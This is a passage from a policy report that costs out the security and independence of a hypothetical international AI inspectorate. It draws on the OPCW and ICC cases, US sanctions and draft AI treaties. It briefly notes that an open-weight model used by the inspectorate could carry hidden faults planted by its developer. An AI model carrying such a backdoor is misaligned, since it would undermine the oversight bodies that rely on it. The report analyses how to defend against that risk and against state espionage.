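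An inspectorate could not buy everything on the list. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can keep out a state's agents, since companies cannot search government intelligence files. An inspectorate could not search them either. Nevo proposed that American agencies test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials. Commercial testers cannot fully imitate this, so the $1 million exercise in the table would be a weaker test than a real attack by a top-tier state.

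Strict security also takes time from everyone else. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a forum post by a member of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, warns AI companies that their researchers would have to wait for approvals and for someone to resolve false alarms. If such delays took 5% of the working time of the inspectorate's other 256 employees, it would lose the work of about 13 people. At $150,000 per employee, the lost time would cost nearly $2 million a year, though it would not appear in any security budget.

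### Working back from the loss

Adding up tasks gives a price, but not a reason to think the price is worth paying. In 2002 the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb proposed a model that compares security spending with the losses it prevents. It has four quantities:

- *L* is the loss if a breach happens.
- *v* is the probability of a breach with no further spending on security.
- *z* is the amount spent.
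- *S*(*z*, *v*) is the probability of a breach after spending that amount.

The expected loss without the spending is *v* × *L*. The net benefit of the spending is the reduction in expected loss minus the cost:

(*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)) × *L* − *z*

The organization should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by only one dollar. Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar helps, but by less than the one before. They studied two classes of function with this property, *S* = *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β and *S* = *v*^(α*z* + 1), where α and β describe how effective the spending is.

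For both classes, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e* of the expected loss, or about 37%. If spending is very effective, a small amount removes most of the risk and there is little reason to spend more. If it is very ineffective, most of the money would be wasted. The best amount comes closest to 37% somewhere between these extremes.

A breach might cost the hypothetical inspectorate $100 million, assuming it would ruin six months of work worth $75 million and that rebuilding the systems would cost $25 million. Suppose the chance of such a breach is 50% a year with no security spending, and that each additional $3 million in annual spending halves it. These assumptions fit the second class of function, with α equal to one third when *z* is in millions of dollars.

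The expected loss is $50 million a year, so the 37% limit is $18.4 million. The best amount to spend is $10.6 million, which would reduce the chance of a breach to about 4%. Beyond that, another dollar would save less than a dollar.

The next table repeats the calculation for larger losses, and for a stronger attacker against whom each halving costs $10 million:

| Loss from a breach | 37% limit | Best amount if $3 million halves the risk | Best amount if $10 million halves the risk |
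|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $18.4 million | $10.6 million | $17.9 million |
| $1 billion | $184 million | $20.6 million | $51.2 million |
| $10 billion | $1.84 billion | $30.5 million | $84.4 million |

The 37% figure is a ceiling, not a target. For a loss of $10 billion, the ceiling is 12 times the inspectorate's entire budget, while the best amount is $30.5 million if spending is effective. Under the same condition, a tenfold increase in the loss adds only about $10 million to the best amount, because each further $3 million halves the remaining risk.

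The cost of reducing the risk therefore matters more than one might expect, and the size of the loss matters less. Nobody has measured what it costs to halve the risk from a top-tier state. According to the post *Implications of the AI security gap*, RAND's experts disagreed fundamentally, with some thinking RAND's level 3 protections would be enough against every attacker and others thinking no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation.

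### A collapsed treaty or an exposed source

The Gordon-Loeb model suits a company that loses customer records better than it suits an inspectorate. A company can expect many moderate losses to average out over the years, but an AI treaty that collapses because member states no longer trust the findings may never be restored. Gordon and Loeb did not intend the model for catastrophic losses or the protection of national assets.

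Governments also have no agreed figure for *L*, the loss if the treaty collapsed. One government might put it at $1 billion because it expects AI to develop slowly, while another might put it at trillions because it fears a disaster. The model cannot settle this disagreement, which is really about how dangerous AI is.

When a source is exposed, the harm falls mainly on someone outside the inspectorate. If the inspectorate counted only its own costs, it might put the loss at a few million dollars for an investigation and legal advice, even if the source went to prison. It should instead treat protecting sources as a minimum requirement and look for the cheapest way to meet it.

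The breach functions are questionable too. An isolated room may give very little protection until its last wall is finished, and then a great deal at once, which breaks the rule that each dollar helps less than the one before. The 37% limit can also fail for functions that meet Gordon and Loeb's general conditions. In 2006 Jan Willemson constructed one for which the best amount to spend can reach 50%. An intelligence service may also respond to better defences by trying harder, so its chance of success depends on more than the inspectorate's spending.

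A break-even calculation avoids some of these problems. Suppose the isolated rooms and networks cost about $4 million a year, with set-up costs spread over several years. If a breach would cost $1 billion, they are worth having as long as they reduce its yearly probability by at least 0.4 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.6%. Member states can judge whether the rooms and networks are probably worth the money without agreeing on an exact loss or probability.

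### What existing bodies spend

The OPCW has had a special fund for cybersecurity, business continuity and physical security since November 2018, seven months after Russia tried to hack its headquarters. It put €1.75 million into this fund for 2026, or 2.1% of its €82.9 million budget (OPCW, 2025). The preliminary budget for 2027 includes no new money for the fund.

Not all of this will go to computers. The decision mentions physical improvements that the OPCW still has to complete after demonstrators forced their way into its main building in December 2021. The fund's existing balance of €4.1 million, already committed or about to be, has no published split between the two either. But the fund would not normally cover the salaries of permanent security staff, so 2.1% probably understates what the OPCW spends on security.

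The OPCW took the €1.75 million from an unusual source, a cash surplus for 2023. Such surpluses come largely from dues that arrive too late to spend in the intended year. Germany also gave €1 million to a trust fund for security and business continuity, according to Diplomat Magazine. The amounts available have varied widely. In its 2021 budget decision, the OPCW (2021) noted a balance of only €55,211 in the special fund. Irregular funding can cover a one-time purchase such as a new door, but a body cannot responsibly rely on it to hire 11 people for a night watch.

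The ICC responded to the 2023 attack with a three-year, €8.3 million plan that includes securing old systems, improving detection and separating networks. Member states reserved the money for this plan. According to the ICC's *Proposed Programme Budget for 2026 of the International Criminal Court* (2025), the Court received €3.4 million in 2025, asked for €2.4 million for 2026, and would need about €2.5 million in 2027.

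| Body and year | Whole budget | Identified security money | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW, 2026 | €82.9 million | €1.75 million | 2.1% | Cybersecurity, business continuity and physical security, through a special fund |
| ICC, 2025 | €195.5 million | €3.4 million | 1.7% | One-off cybersecurity improvements |
| ICC, 2026 (proposed) | €197.5 million | €2.4 million | 1.2% | One-off cybersecurity improvements |
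| Invented inspectorate | $150 million | $12.3 million | 8.2% | All yearly security costs, but not set-up |

The table compares the inspectorate's complete yearly budget with special projects elsewhere, which makes the inspectorate's share look extravagant. If we guess that the ICC also spends €1.75 million, or 10% of its recurrent IT costs, on security, its total for 2026 would be about €4.2 million, or 2.1% of its budget. This would still be only a quarter of the inspectorate's share.

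Part of that gap comes from guards, vetting and other costs that the Court's cybersecurity plan leaves out. The rest may mean that the estimate is too high or that the Court spends too little. Two known attacks in two years are some evidence that it spends too little, though a court with an adequate budget might also suffer two attacks.

The set-up costs match better. The inspectorate's monitoring system, isolated networks and checked hardware would cost $9.6 million with the reserve, about the same as the ICC's plan. But the Court has five times as many people, so the inspectorate would spend far more per person. The IAEA's MOSAIC project, which modernized the computer systems behind its nuclear inspections and ended in 2018, cost about €41 million. The project covered much more than security, and the IAEA's budget is about three times the inspectorate's, so the comparison suggests at most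 that $23 million is not absurd.

The ICC's experience also shows why a budget should separate one-off costs from yearly ones. Its budget committee heard that the new security measures might increase recurrent IT costs. Member states had frozen those costs, and the Court said it might struggle to stay within the limit. Trust funds that paid for some software licences and replacement hardware were running out, and governments were lending it fewer experts. The Court could therefore finish its three-year plan and then lack the money to operate what it had built.

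Even with money reserved, the Court postponed some of the planned investments to 2027 to keep its 2026 budget down, and so asked for €1.05 million less than in 2025. Its proposal was dated two weeks after it announced the second attack.

AI companies offer only one very rough figure for the highest level of security. Nevo estimated that full-scale level 5 facilities in the United States would require "tens of billions in funding". That estimate covers government-owned data centres built to train and run leading models behind very strong defences, so it is a poor guide to the price of a secure archive. But it shows why the inspectorate should not keep copies of the models it examines. Keeping them would mean protecting terabytes of weights as well as its own files, and $12 million a year would probably be far too little for that.

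### Holding less, sharing more or starting small

If the inspectors examined technical data on developers' premises and brought back only their conclusions and the evidence for any violation, the isolated rooms could shrink from 500 to 150 square metres. The isolated networks could need half as much equipment and four engineers instead of six. Set-up costs would fall from $23.4 million to $16.8 million, but yearly costs would fall only from $12.3 million to $11.4 million, because staff would still have to watch the archive at night.

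Holding less data also reduces the harm from a breach, so the benefit is greater than the modest saving. The nuclear test-ban organization goes further by sharing its monitoring data with member states, so it mainly has to show that the data is genuine and keep it flowing. An AI inspectorate could share some data in the same way, but not the names of its sources or companies' technical secrets.

The inspectorate could also pay a shared provider to monitor its ordinary office network. Suppose this costs $500,000 a year, halves the inspectorate's spending on monitoring tools and leaves it with only one round-the-clock post to staff, for the isolated archive. It would then need six people on watch instead of 11. Set-up costs would fall slightly to $22.2 million, and yearly costs would fall to $11 million.

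UNICC already has a 24-hour monitoring centre and an incident response team, but consultants made up 317 of its 687 personnel in 2025. The inspectorate would have to ask how UNICC vets its consultants and make sure that none of them can access the archive.

Starting small saves less than one might hope. Imagine that the inspectorate begins with 60 staff and $30 million a year, and cuts each part of the security programme as far as it can:

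- It still needs 11 people to fill two posts day and night, and 11 guards.
- It employs nine other specialists: two responders, one tester, one vetting officer, three network engineers, one hardware specialist and the CISO.
- It spends $500,000 a year on monitoring software and the same on an outside attack exercise.
- It vets 80 people, builds 150 square metres of isolated rooms and buys 12 field kits, at the same unit prices as before.
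- It spends $1 million on a monitoring system, $1.5 million on isolated networks, $500,000 on checked hardware, and $1.5 million on doors and barriers.

With the same rules for replacement, upkeep and overruns, set-up costs $8 million, and security costs $6.5 million a year, or 22% of the budget. Security staff fill 31 of the 60 posts. Member states would reasonably question whether an inspectorate should devote this much of its money and staff to security.

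A small inspectorate therefore needs outside help. If a shared provider took over at night and at weekends for $300,000 a year, two people could keep watch during working hours. If the host country also provided the guards, yearly costs would fall to $4.2 million, or 14% of the budget. Both arrangements would make the inspectorate more dependent on others, which has dangers.

| Version | Set-up | Yearly cost | Share of yearly budget |
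|---|---|---|---|
| 300 staff, as first described | $23.4 million | $12.3 million | 8% |
| 300 staff, holding less data | $16.8 million | $11.4 million | 8% |
| 300 staff, with shared monitoring | $22.2 million | $11.0 million | 7% |
| 300 staff, with both changes | $15.6 million | $10.0 million | 7% |
| 60 staff, alone | $8.0 million | $6.5 million | 22% |
| 60 staff, with shared monitoring and host-country guards | $8.0 million | $4.2 million | 14% |

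A new inspectorate should start the expensive building work before it grows, because such work has a long lead time. Moving an archive from ordinary offices into an isolated room later would not protect anything a spy had already copied. The inspectorate could build one small isolated room before it receives its first declaration, in a building with space for more.

The set-up money should go into a fund that carries over from year to year, like the OPCW's, while regular income should cover yearly costs. The governing body should approve both amounts together.

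### A range

The low end of the range for the 300-person inspectorate is $16 million for set-up and then $10 million a year, assuming less data and shared monitoring.

The high estimate assumes that the inspectorate keeps two people on watch over its ordinary network and two more over its isolated one, which takes 22 people instead of 11. It also assumes that specialists cost $240,000 each, that outside testers attack four times a year instead of once, and that the rooms and isolated networks cost twice as much to build and equip. Security would then cost $34 million to set up and $21 million a year after that.

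A reasonable range is therefore $10–21 million a year, or 7–14% of the inspectorate's budget, plus $16–34 million at the start. The task estimate of $12.3 million falls in the lower half. The optimal spending levels from the Gordon-Loeb model start at about the same level, but they are weak support because they rest on an invented price for halving the risk.

The number and pay of specialists affect the yearly cost most. They account for nearly half of the $12.3 million estimate and more than half of the difference between it and the high end. Each additional post staffed around the clock costs almost $1 million a year. The price of shielded rooms affects the yearly cost much less, though it may attract more attention in a budget debate. Doubling it would add $6 million at the start but only $250,000 a year.

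All these figures assume that the inspectorate only has to make a breach unlikely, detect one quickly and recover from it. If member states wanted confidence that no top-tier state could ever read the inspectorate's files, even $21 million a year would not be enough.

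## Independence: from whom and by what means

Even with an adequate security budget, an AI inspectorate would depend on governments for income, on a host country for its premises and on companies for computers and software. Each dependency gives an outsider some power over the inspectorate. The outsider might withhold something it needs, such as dues or software updates, or learn something it wants to keep secret, and a cloud provider can do both.

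### Four kinds of independence

An inspectorate could be independent of four groups:

- its funders, if none of them could change a finding by threatening not to pay;
- its host state, if the host's police and intelligence services could neither stop its work nor read its files;
- the states and companies it inspects, if they could not choose their own inspectors, block a finding or see it early;
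- its suppliers of cloud services, hardware and AI, if it could replace any of them before its work stopped and none could read its files.

The International Criminal Court is financially independent of the United States, which never joined the Court, pays it no dues and so cannot cut its budget. But the Court depends on American suppliers. At the beginning of 2025, more than 90% of its work relied directly or indirectly on American companies, according to a Court official cited by sanctions researcher James Patrick Sexton in Asser Institute's *[Explainer] US sanctions against the ICC* (2026).

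An inspectorate funded by inspection fees, much as WIPO is funded by patent fees, would not need dues from governments, but it would depend on the companies it inspected. If three developers each paid a third of its income and one moved its data centres to a non-member country, the inspectorate would lose a third of its budget.

Complete independence is rarely possible, so it helps to estimate how much power each outsider has over the inspectorate. Suppose the inspectorate could work for 30 days without its email supplier but would need 120 days to replace it. The supplier, or a government that controls the supplier, could then threaten the inspectorate with a 90-day stoppage. A second email system, kept ready but seldom used, would remove most of that threat.

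### The defence dilemma

The wish to be independent of inspected states and companies may conflict with the need for protection against spies. The argument runs as follows:

1. Defence against a top-tier state takes skills held mainly by such states and a few companies.
2. Those states and companies are the ones the inspectorate would inspect.
3. Whoever helps to defend a system can learn its secrets.
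4. So the inspectorate has to choose between strong defences and independence.

The first premise is true of some tasks. Vetting staff thoroughly requires access to intelligence files, and testing the defences realistically requires people who know of unpublished software flaws. But an inspectorate needs no intelligence service to isolate an archive, keep backups offline, delete old data or give member states fingerprints of its findings. It could also hire former government specialists, who would bring much of the necessary skill, though not up-to-date knowledge of secret flaws.

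The second premise is only partly true. The United States and China have both leading AI developers and very capable intelligence services. But the Netherlands has no leading AI developer, and its military intelligence service stopped the Russian team outside the OPCW. Many security companies do not develop leading AI models either, though Google and Microsoft sell both security services and AI. The inspectorate could therefore choose a helper it does not inspect, but allied governments share intelligence, so the helper might pass on what it learned to a state that the inspectorate does inspect.

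The third premise is the weakest, because some kinds of help reveal far more to the helper than others. The Dutch officers who protected the OPCW watched a car and a hotel, which they could do without reading any of the OPCW's files.

| Help | What the helper could learn | A way to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about attackers | Almost nothing, if the inspectorate only receives them | Send no automatic reports back |
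| Police and counter-intelligence outside the building | Who comes and goes | Let officers enter only by invitation |
| Checking equipment before use | Which equipment the inspectorate uses | Never use a machine that the helper has handled |
| Test attacks | Where the defences are weak | Test a copy of the network that contains invented files |
| Monitoring | Who opens which files, and sometimes what is in them | Leave the archive to the inspectorate's own staff |
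| Repairs after a breach | Possibly everything on the affected machines | Let outsiders advise while staff do the work |

The conclusion is therefore too strong. An inspectorate can accept the first three kinds of help from almost anyone with little loss of independence. The dilemma remains for the last three, especially for repairs after a breach, when the inspectorate would be under pressure to accept whatever help it could get. It should choose in advance who would help after a breach and agree with them on what they may see.

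### Getting help without giving up secrets

The inspectorate could let rival states check each other's work. Suppose it buys 30 identical laptops from an American company and thinks American intelligence may have tampered with some of them. It picks 10 at random for Chinese experts to take apart and never uses those 10 again. The experts never touch the other 20, which go into use. If three of the 30 laptops contain hidden devices and the experts always recognize such a device, they have a 72% chance of finding at least one.

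Rivalry gives the experts a reason to look carefully, but not always to report what they find. If they discover an ordinary software flaw, their government may prefer to keep it secret and use it. The inspectorate could test their honesty by planting a few flaws and seeing whether they report them. This would catch a team that reported nothing, but a clever team might report the easy flaws and keep the best one for its government. Two rivals might also prefer a weak inspectorate, for example if each was secretly breaking the agreement.

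When designs are published, experts from any state, universities and private researchers can all look for flaws, so an inspectorate does not have to trust any single helper. The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. An inspectorate could publish the design of its field kits and the software that makes its fingerprints, but keep its passwords, encryption keys and network plans secret. Published designs also make suppliers easier to replace, because another company can build the same kit.

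Publishing a chip's design does not guarantee that anyone competent will examine it, or prove that a particular chip matches it, so the inspectorate would still have to take some machines apart.

The inspectorate's own cleared staff could do the most sensitive work. They would have no other employer, but they would still have nationalities, families and perhaps pensions from governments they used to work for. A government that vets its own citizens would also clear its own spy, so the inspectorate should treat a national clearance as one piece of evidence and make its own checks.

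Suppose six engineers can open the archive and each has a 5% chance of secretly working for a state. The chance that at least one of them does is about 26%. If opening the archive takes two engineers, the chance that a given pair are both spies is 0.25%, assuming the two risks are independent. Choosing each pair from rival countries would make collusion even less likely. The drawback is that two engineers must always be available.

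When a UN organization stores data with an outside company, its internal auditors may lose their authority over that data. Partly for this reason, Flores Callejas and colleagues wanted UN bodies to demand independent audit reports from cloud companies and to write the right to check compliance into their contracts. They also heard from experts that the leading cloud companies probably protected data better than any single UN organization could, and found only one organization that had kept a particularly sensitive part of its data entirely off the cloud. That organization could afford a good alternative.

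A contract protects best against carelessness and ordinary commercial temptation. It cannot release a company from its own country's laws, and a secret government order might forbid the company to tell its client about a breach of the contract. An inspectorate should therefore encrypt its files before they reach the company and keep the keys itself. This works for storage and backups but not for services that have to read the data, such as most email filters.

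### What legal immunity does

UN organizations' data and archives are inviolable, so governments must protect them and may not search, seize or interfere with them. The organizations have to cooperate with national authorities only as far as this does not interfere with their independent work, so cooperation is "always voluntary", as Flores Callejas and colleagues put it.

These rules are useful against a government that acts openly. If a company in the host country sued the inspectorate and sought its inspection notes in court, the inspectorate could refuse. After a burglary, it could invite police to examine the broken door but keep them out of the archive, and they could not use the break-in as an excuse to copy its servers.

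Immunity protects the inspectorate much less against espionage, because spies take information without requesting access. It makes the theft unlawful and gives the inspectorate grounds to protest, but the inspectorate must first detect the theft and identify the thief. If the host's own intelligence service is responsible, the host government has violated its duty to protect the inspectorate.

A cloud company that holds a UN organization's data can change owners, even across borders, and a court in the new owner's country might then demand the data. The organization would assert its immunity there too, but it might have to argue the case before a judge who had never dealt with a UN organization. UNICC avoids part of this problem by extending its own immunities to the data it hosts.

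An inspectorate outside the UN would have no immunity until a treaty or an agreement with its host provided it. In negotiating these terms, its founders could ask for more protection than UN bodies usually have. Dutch officials briefed the OPCW's head almost six months after they stopped the attack on it. An agreement could require the host to warn the inspectorate's security chief of an attack within, say, seven days, with a short extension if a warning would endanger an operation. This rule wouldn't help if the host itself were the intruder, but it would help in the more likely case that a friendly host was slow to give warning.

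### The Court's suppliers under US sanctions

Immunity also does not oblige anyone to do business with an organization. On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court as a whole, having already sanctioned more than a dozen people. Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke of "cutting off their resources and crippling its ability to operate", according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026).

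The US Treasury issued four licences, or exemptions, on the same day. One allows the activities needed to keep the Court running for 180 days, until early April 2027. Another covers IT services and has no end date. It lets American companies supply, develop and maintain business software for the Court, according to Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it was relaying a report in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, and Xinhua also mentions the exemption.

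The licences reduce the immediate harm but do not make the Court independent, because the United States can withdraw them at any time. Sexton expects companies in Europe and elsewhere to leave anyway, because the financial and reputational risk is too great for most of them.

The Russian technology news site CNews (2026) reports that ProcoliX, a Dutch supplier of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the Court in September, before the sanctions on the whole institution. This is some evidence that replacing an American supplier with a European one is not enough if the European company needs American customers, banks or software.

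The Court had also stopped using Microsoft's software by late September. Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), a report from the Dutch news agency ANP, presents this as the Court's own preparation for sanctions. Azernews' *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* (2026) reports that Microsoft ended the relationship, but its information comes from a defence lawyer via the Russian agency TASS, so the ANP account seems more reliable. The difference matters because an organization that chooses when to leave can test the new system first, while one that suddenly loses its supplier may have to move confidential files in a hurry.

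Payments may be harder to replace than software. The Hague Insider (2026) reports in *The Hague races to secure ICC payments as US sanctions deadline looms* that in early November the Dutch government had only weeks to find a way to keep the Court's international payments flowing, a task the foreign minister called "challenging". Even a security team with good defences will soon be in trouble if it cannot pay its staff or renew its software.

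The Netherlands could promise to protect Dutch companies that continue to serve the Court. The EU could activate its Blocking Statute, a law that would forbid European companies to obey these sanctions and let governments fine those that did. Sexton doubts that the statute would work, because a bank that had to choose between a €10 million fine and losing a €500 million business would pay the fine.

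The Court is an imperfect comparison for an AI inspectorate. The United States opposes the Court's claim to jurisdiction over Americans, but if it joined a treaty creating an AI inspectorate, it would presumably have agreed to the inspectorate's rules. The treaty could also forbid members from sanctioning the inspectorate, its staff or its suppliers. But a government that disliked a finding might leave the treaty, and the ban would then no longer bind it.

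Sanctions can also reach individuals. A US Treasury notice of 18 August 2026, OFAC's *International Criminal Court-related Designations; Venezuela-related Designation*, targeted the Court's president, Tomoko Akane. An inspector in the same position might lose the use of a bank card or an online account in the middle of a visit. The inspectorate should be able to pay for travel and provide access to files without relying on accounts in the inspectors' own names.

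An inspectorate would be safest if it ran its essential systems on its own computers, with software that nobody could switch off remotely and enough spare parts for a year or two. Doing this for everything would be expensive, but it would cost much less to cover only the systems the inspectorate would need most in a dispute with a powerful government, which are the archive, the inspectors' field kits and one simple way of communicating.

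### Borrowed equipment, experts and AI models

Member states develop inspection equipment for the IAEA through national support programmes and lend it specialists, known as "cost-free experts", whose salaries they pay. This gives the agency skills it could not otherwise afford. It also means a government can take an expert back, and that some of the people who know the equipment best have worked for a member state and may do so again.

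An agency can borrow equipment and experts without becoming dependent on the states that provide them. It can ask experts from another country to examine a donated camera, learn to repair it and seal it so that tampering shows. It can also give a borrowed expert a task that requires no access to findings, such as designing a sensor. Borrowing becomes dangerous when one state supplies both the equipment and the only people who understand it.

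In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the monitoring system that UN weapons inspectors used in Iraq in the 1990s, and had listened to the Iraqi military without the UN agency's knowledge. The affair supports the third premise of the dilemma. It also shows that a helper may want secrets other than the inspectors' own. An intelligence service could use an AI inspectorate's cameras to spy on a data centre, and the inspected country would then have good reason to refuse further visits.

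AI tools create a newer kind of dependence. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). An inspectorate that used one of these models to sort security alerts would have lost it for 19 days, regardless of its own conduct or any agreement it had with Anthropic.

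The order was not aimed at an international body, and 19 days is a short time. But security alerts would have kept arriving, and an attacker who knew about the withdrawal could have struck then. An inspectorate should be able to do each essential task with a second model or with people. An open-weight model on its own computers would be a sensible reserve, because nobody can withdraw a copy it already has. The inspectorate would still have to test that model for hidden faults, since the developer might be one of the companies it inspects.

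### Who could starve the inspectorate, and how fast

Funding designs differ in who can cut off the money and how much warning the inspectorate would get. The hypothetical inspectorate from the previous section spends $150 million a year, or $12.5 million a month. Suppose one member state owes a quarter of the annual budget in assessed dues. If every other state pays in January and that state pays nothing, the inspectorate runs out of cash at the end of September. If the state owes half, the money lasts until the end of June.

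Members can also leave. Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger, Venezuela and Chad all announced within about a year that they would quit the International Criminal Court. Quell (2026) reports in *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* that a US State Department spokesperson welcomed this and hoped more would follow. None of the five is among the Court's largest contributors, and a withdrawal takes effect only after a year, so the Court has time to adjust its budget. An AI treaty could require a longer notice period.

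Earmarked gifts are less reliable. The UN system's Cybersecurity Fund had a preliminary target of $30 million and a two-year funding goal, and UNICC (2024) expected to ask donors for new money every three to five years after that. Luxembourg's pledge is slightly less than 10% of the target. Giving donors seats on the fund's committee is reasonable because the fund serves many organizations. On an inspectorate's committee, however, a donor might learn which weaknesses had not yet been fixed, and that donor might be one of the states under inspection.

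A reserve of $75 million would let the inspectorate replace a missing quarter of its income for two years, or a missing half for one. Member states could still refuse to refill the reserve, or vote to take some of it back when their own budgets were tight. The founding treaty could make taking money back difficult by requiring a large majority.

An endowment is a sum that the inspectorate invests, spending only part of the return. If it could safely spend 3% of the endowment a year, it would need $5 billion to cover its whole budget, or $410 million to cover only the $12.3 million it spends on security. No government could then cut off this funding by withholding dues. But governments are unlikely to give up so much money and influence at once, and a body that never has to ask for money may spend it carelessly.

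The Court's case shows that a government can freeze reserves or endowments within a day if the money is held in its country or in banks that fear that government. Dividing the money among banks in several countries would reduce this risk, although banks outside the United States may also obey American sanctions.

| Design | Who could starve the inspectorate | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed dues | Large payers, or whoever can block the budget | Six to nine months in the examples above |
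| Earmarked gifts | Each donor, for the work that its gift pays for | When the pledge ends, or at once if the money has not arrived |
| Multi-year reserve | Members that refuse to refill it | One to two years in the examples above |
| Endowment | Nobody, by withholding dues | – |
| Any money in a bank | A government that can freeze the account | A day |

A mixture of funding sources would probably work best. Assessed dues could pay the yearly costs, and a reserve restricted to security could cover two years of protection. The reserve would be $24.6 million, about a sixth of one year's budget. In a funding dispute, the inspectorate might have to stop visiting data centres, but it could still protect the information it already held. Gifts could pay for one-off purchases, provided that donors had no say in the inspectorate's defences.

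### What proposals for an AI treaty say

Proposals for verifying AI agreements focus more on the secrets of inspected parties than on those of the inspectors. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that wants to prevent the creation of AI far more capable than humans. The treaty would create a technical body to coordinate inspections, under an Executive Council initially consisting of the United States and China.

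The technical body would have little independence from these two states. The council would appoint the body's director-general and could recall them, and each council member could veto the body's decisions. Only council members would pay dues. The council would adopt the budget by consensus, so either state could apparently block it. Inspectors representing both states would have to approve every training run above a certain size.

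This is deliberate, since Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to rely on their own intelligence services and want the technical body to do only what must be done centrally. A good argument for this design is that if both states receive the information about declared training runs anyway, neither has to break in to get it, and the body needs less protection from them. But other countries would have to trust findings that either power could block, and an employee in either country who wanted to report a violation might hesitate to tell a body whose head their own government could help remove.

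The draft bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of a training facility and requires a record of their access to code and data there. The division that collects information must protect secrets and offer confidential channels for reports, including anonymous ones. Scher and colleagues also suggest borrowing a rule from intelligence-sharing arrangements, under which nobody may pass on information without the consent of the state that supplied it. The rule would encourage states to share, but a state could use it to stop the body from showing its evidence to the accused.

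The article on training addresses the body's own defences only by stating that the body "will maintain robust security practices". The founding article lists seven technical divisions, none devoted to security, and sets no minimum security budget. It also names no host country and provides no reserve in case the council cannot agree on a budget.

The draft needs more detail on two other points. The body can ask for copies of models during and after training, but the arrangements are left to a later annex. If the copies left the developer's premises, the body would have to pay to protect model weights as well as its own files. The draft also counts "cyber" capabilities among the technical means that states may use to check on one another, without specifying whether a state may use them against the technical body. A single sentence could put the body's systems off limits. It would not stop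 a determined spy, but states could no longer use the definition as an excuse.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests cameras in data centres to make sure nobody tampers with chips or verification equipment. It also suggests checking a data centre's design during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites, to rule out hidden rooms. These measures protect the evidence before it reaches the inspectorate, when fingerprints cannot yet help.

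*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes inspections that cover only the largest groups of AI chips and protect trade secrets. It notes that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the ban on biological weapons because it feared losing such secrets. Reaching an agreement therefore also depends on the inspectorate's own security, since companies are unlikely to admit inspectors from a body that leaks.

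*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls for significant early investment in security so that inspectors can be sure they know about every use of a model. This refers mainly to the security of AI development, but the advice to invest early applies equally to the inspectorate.
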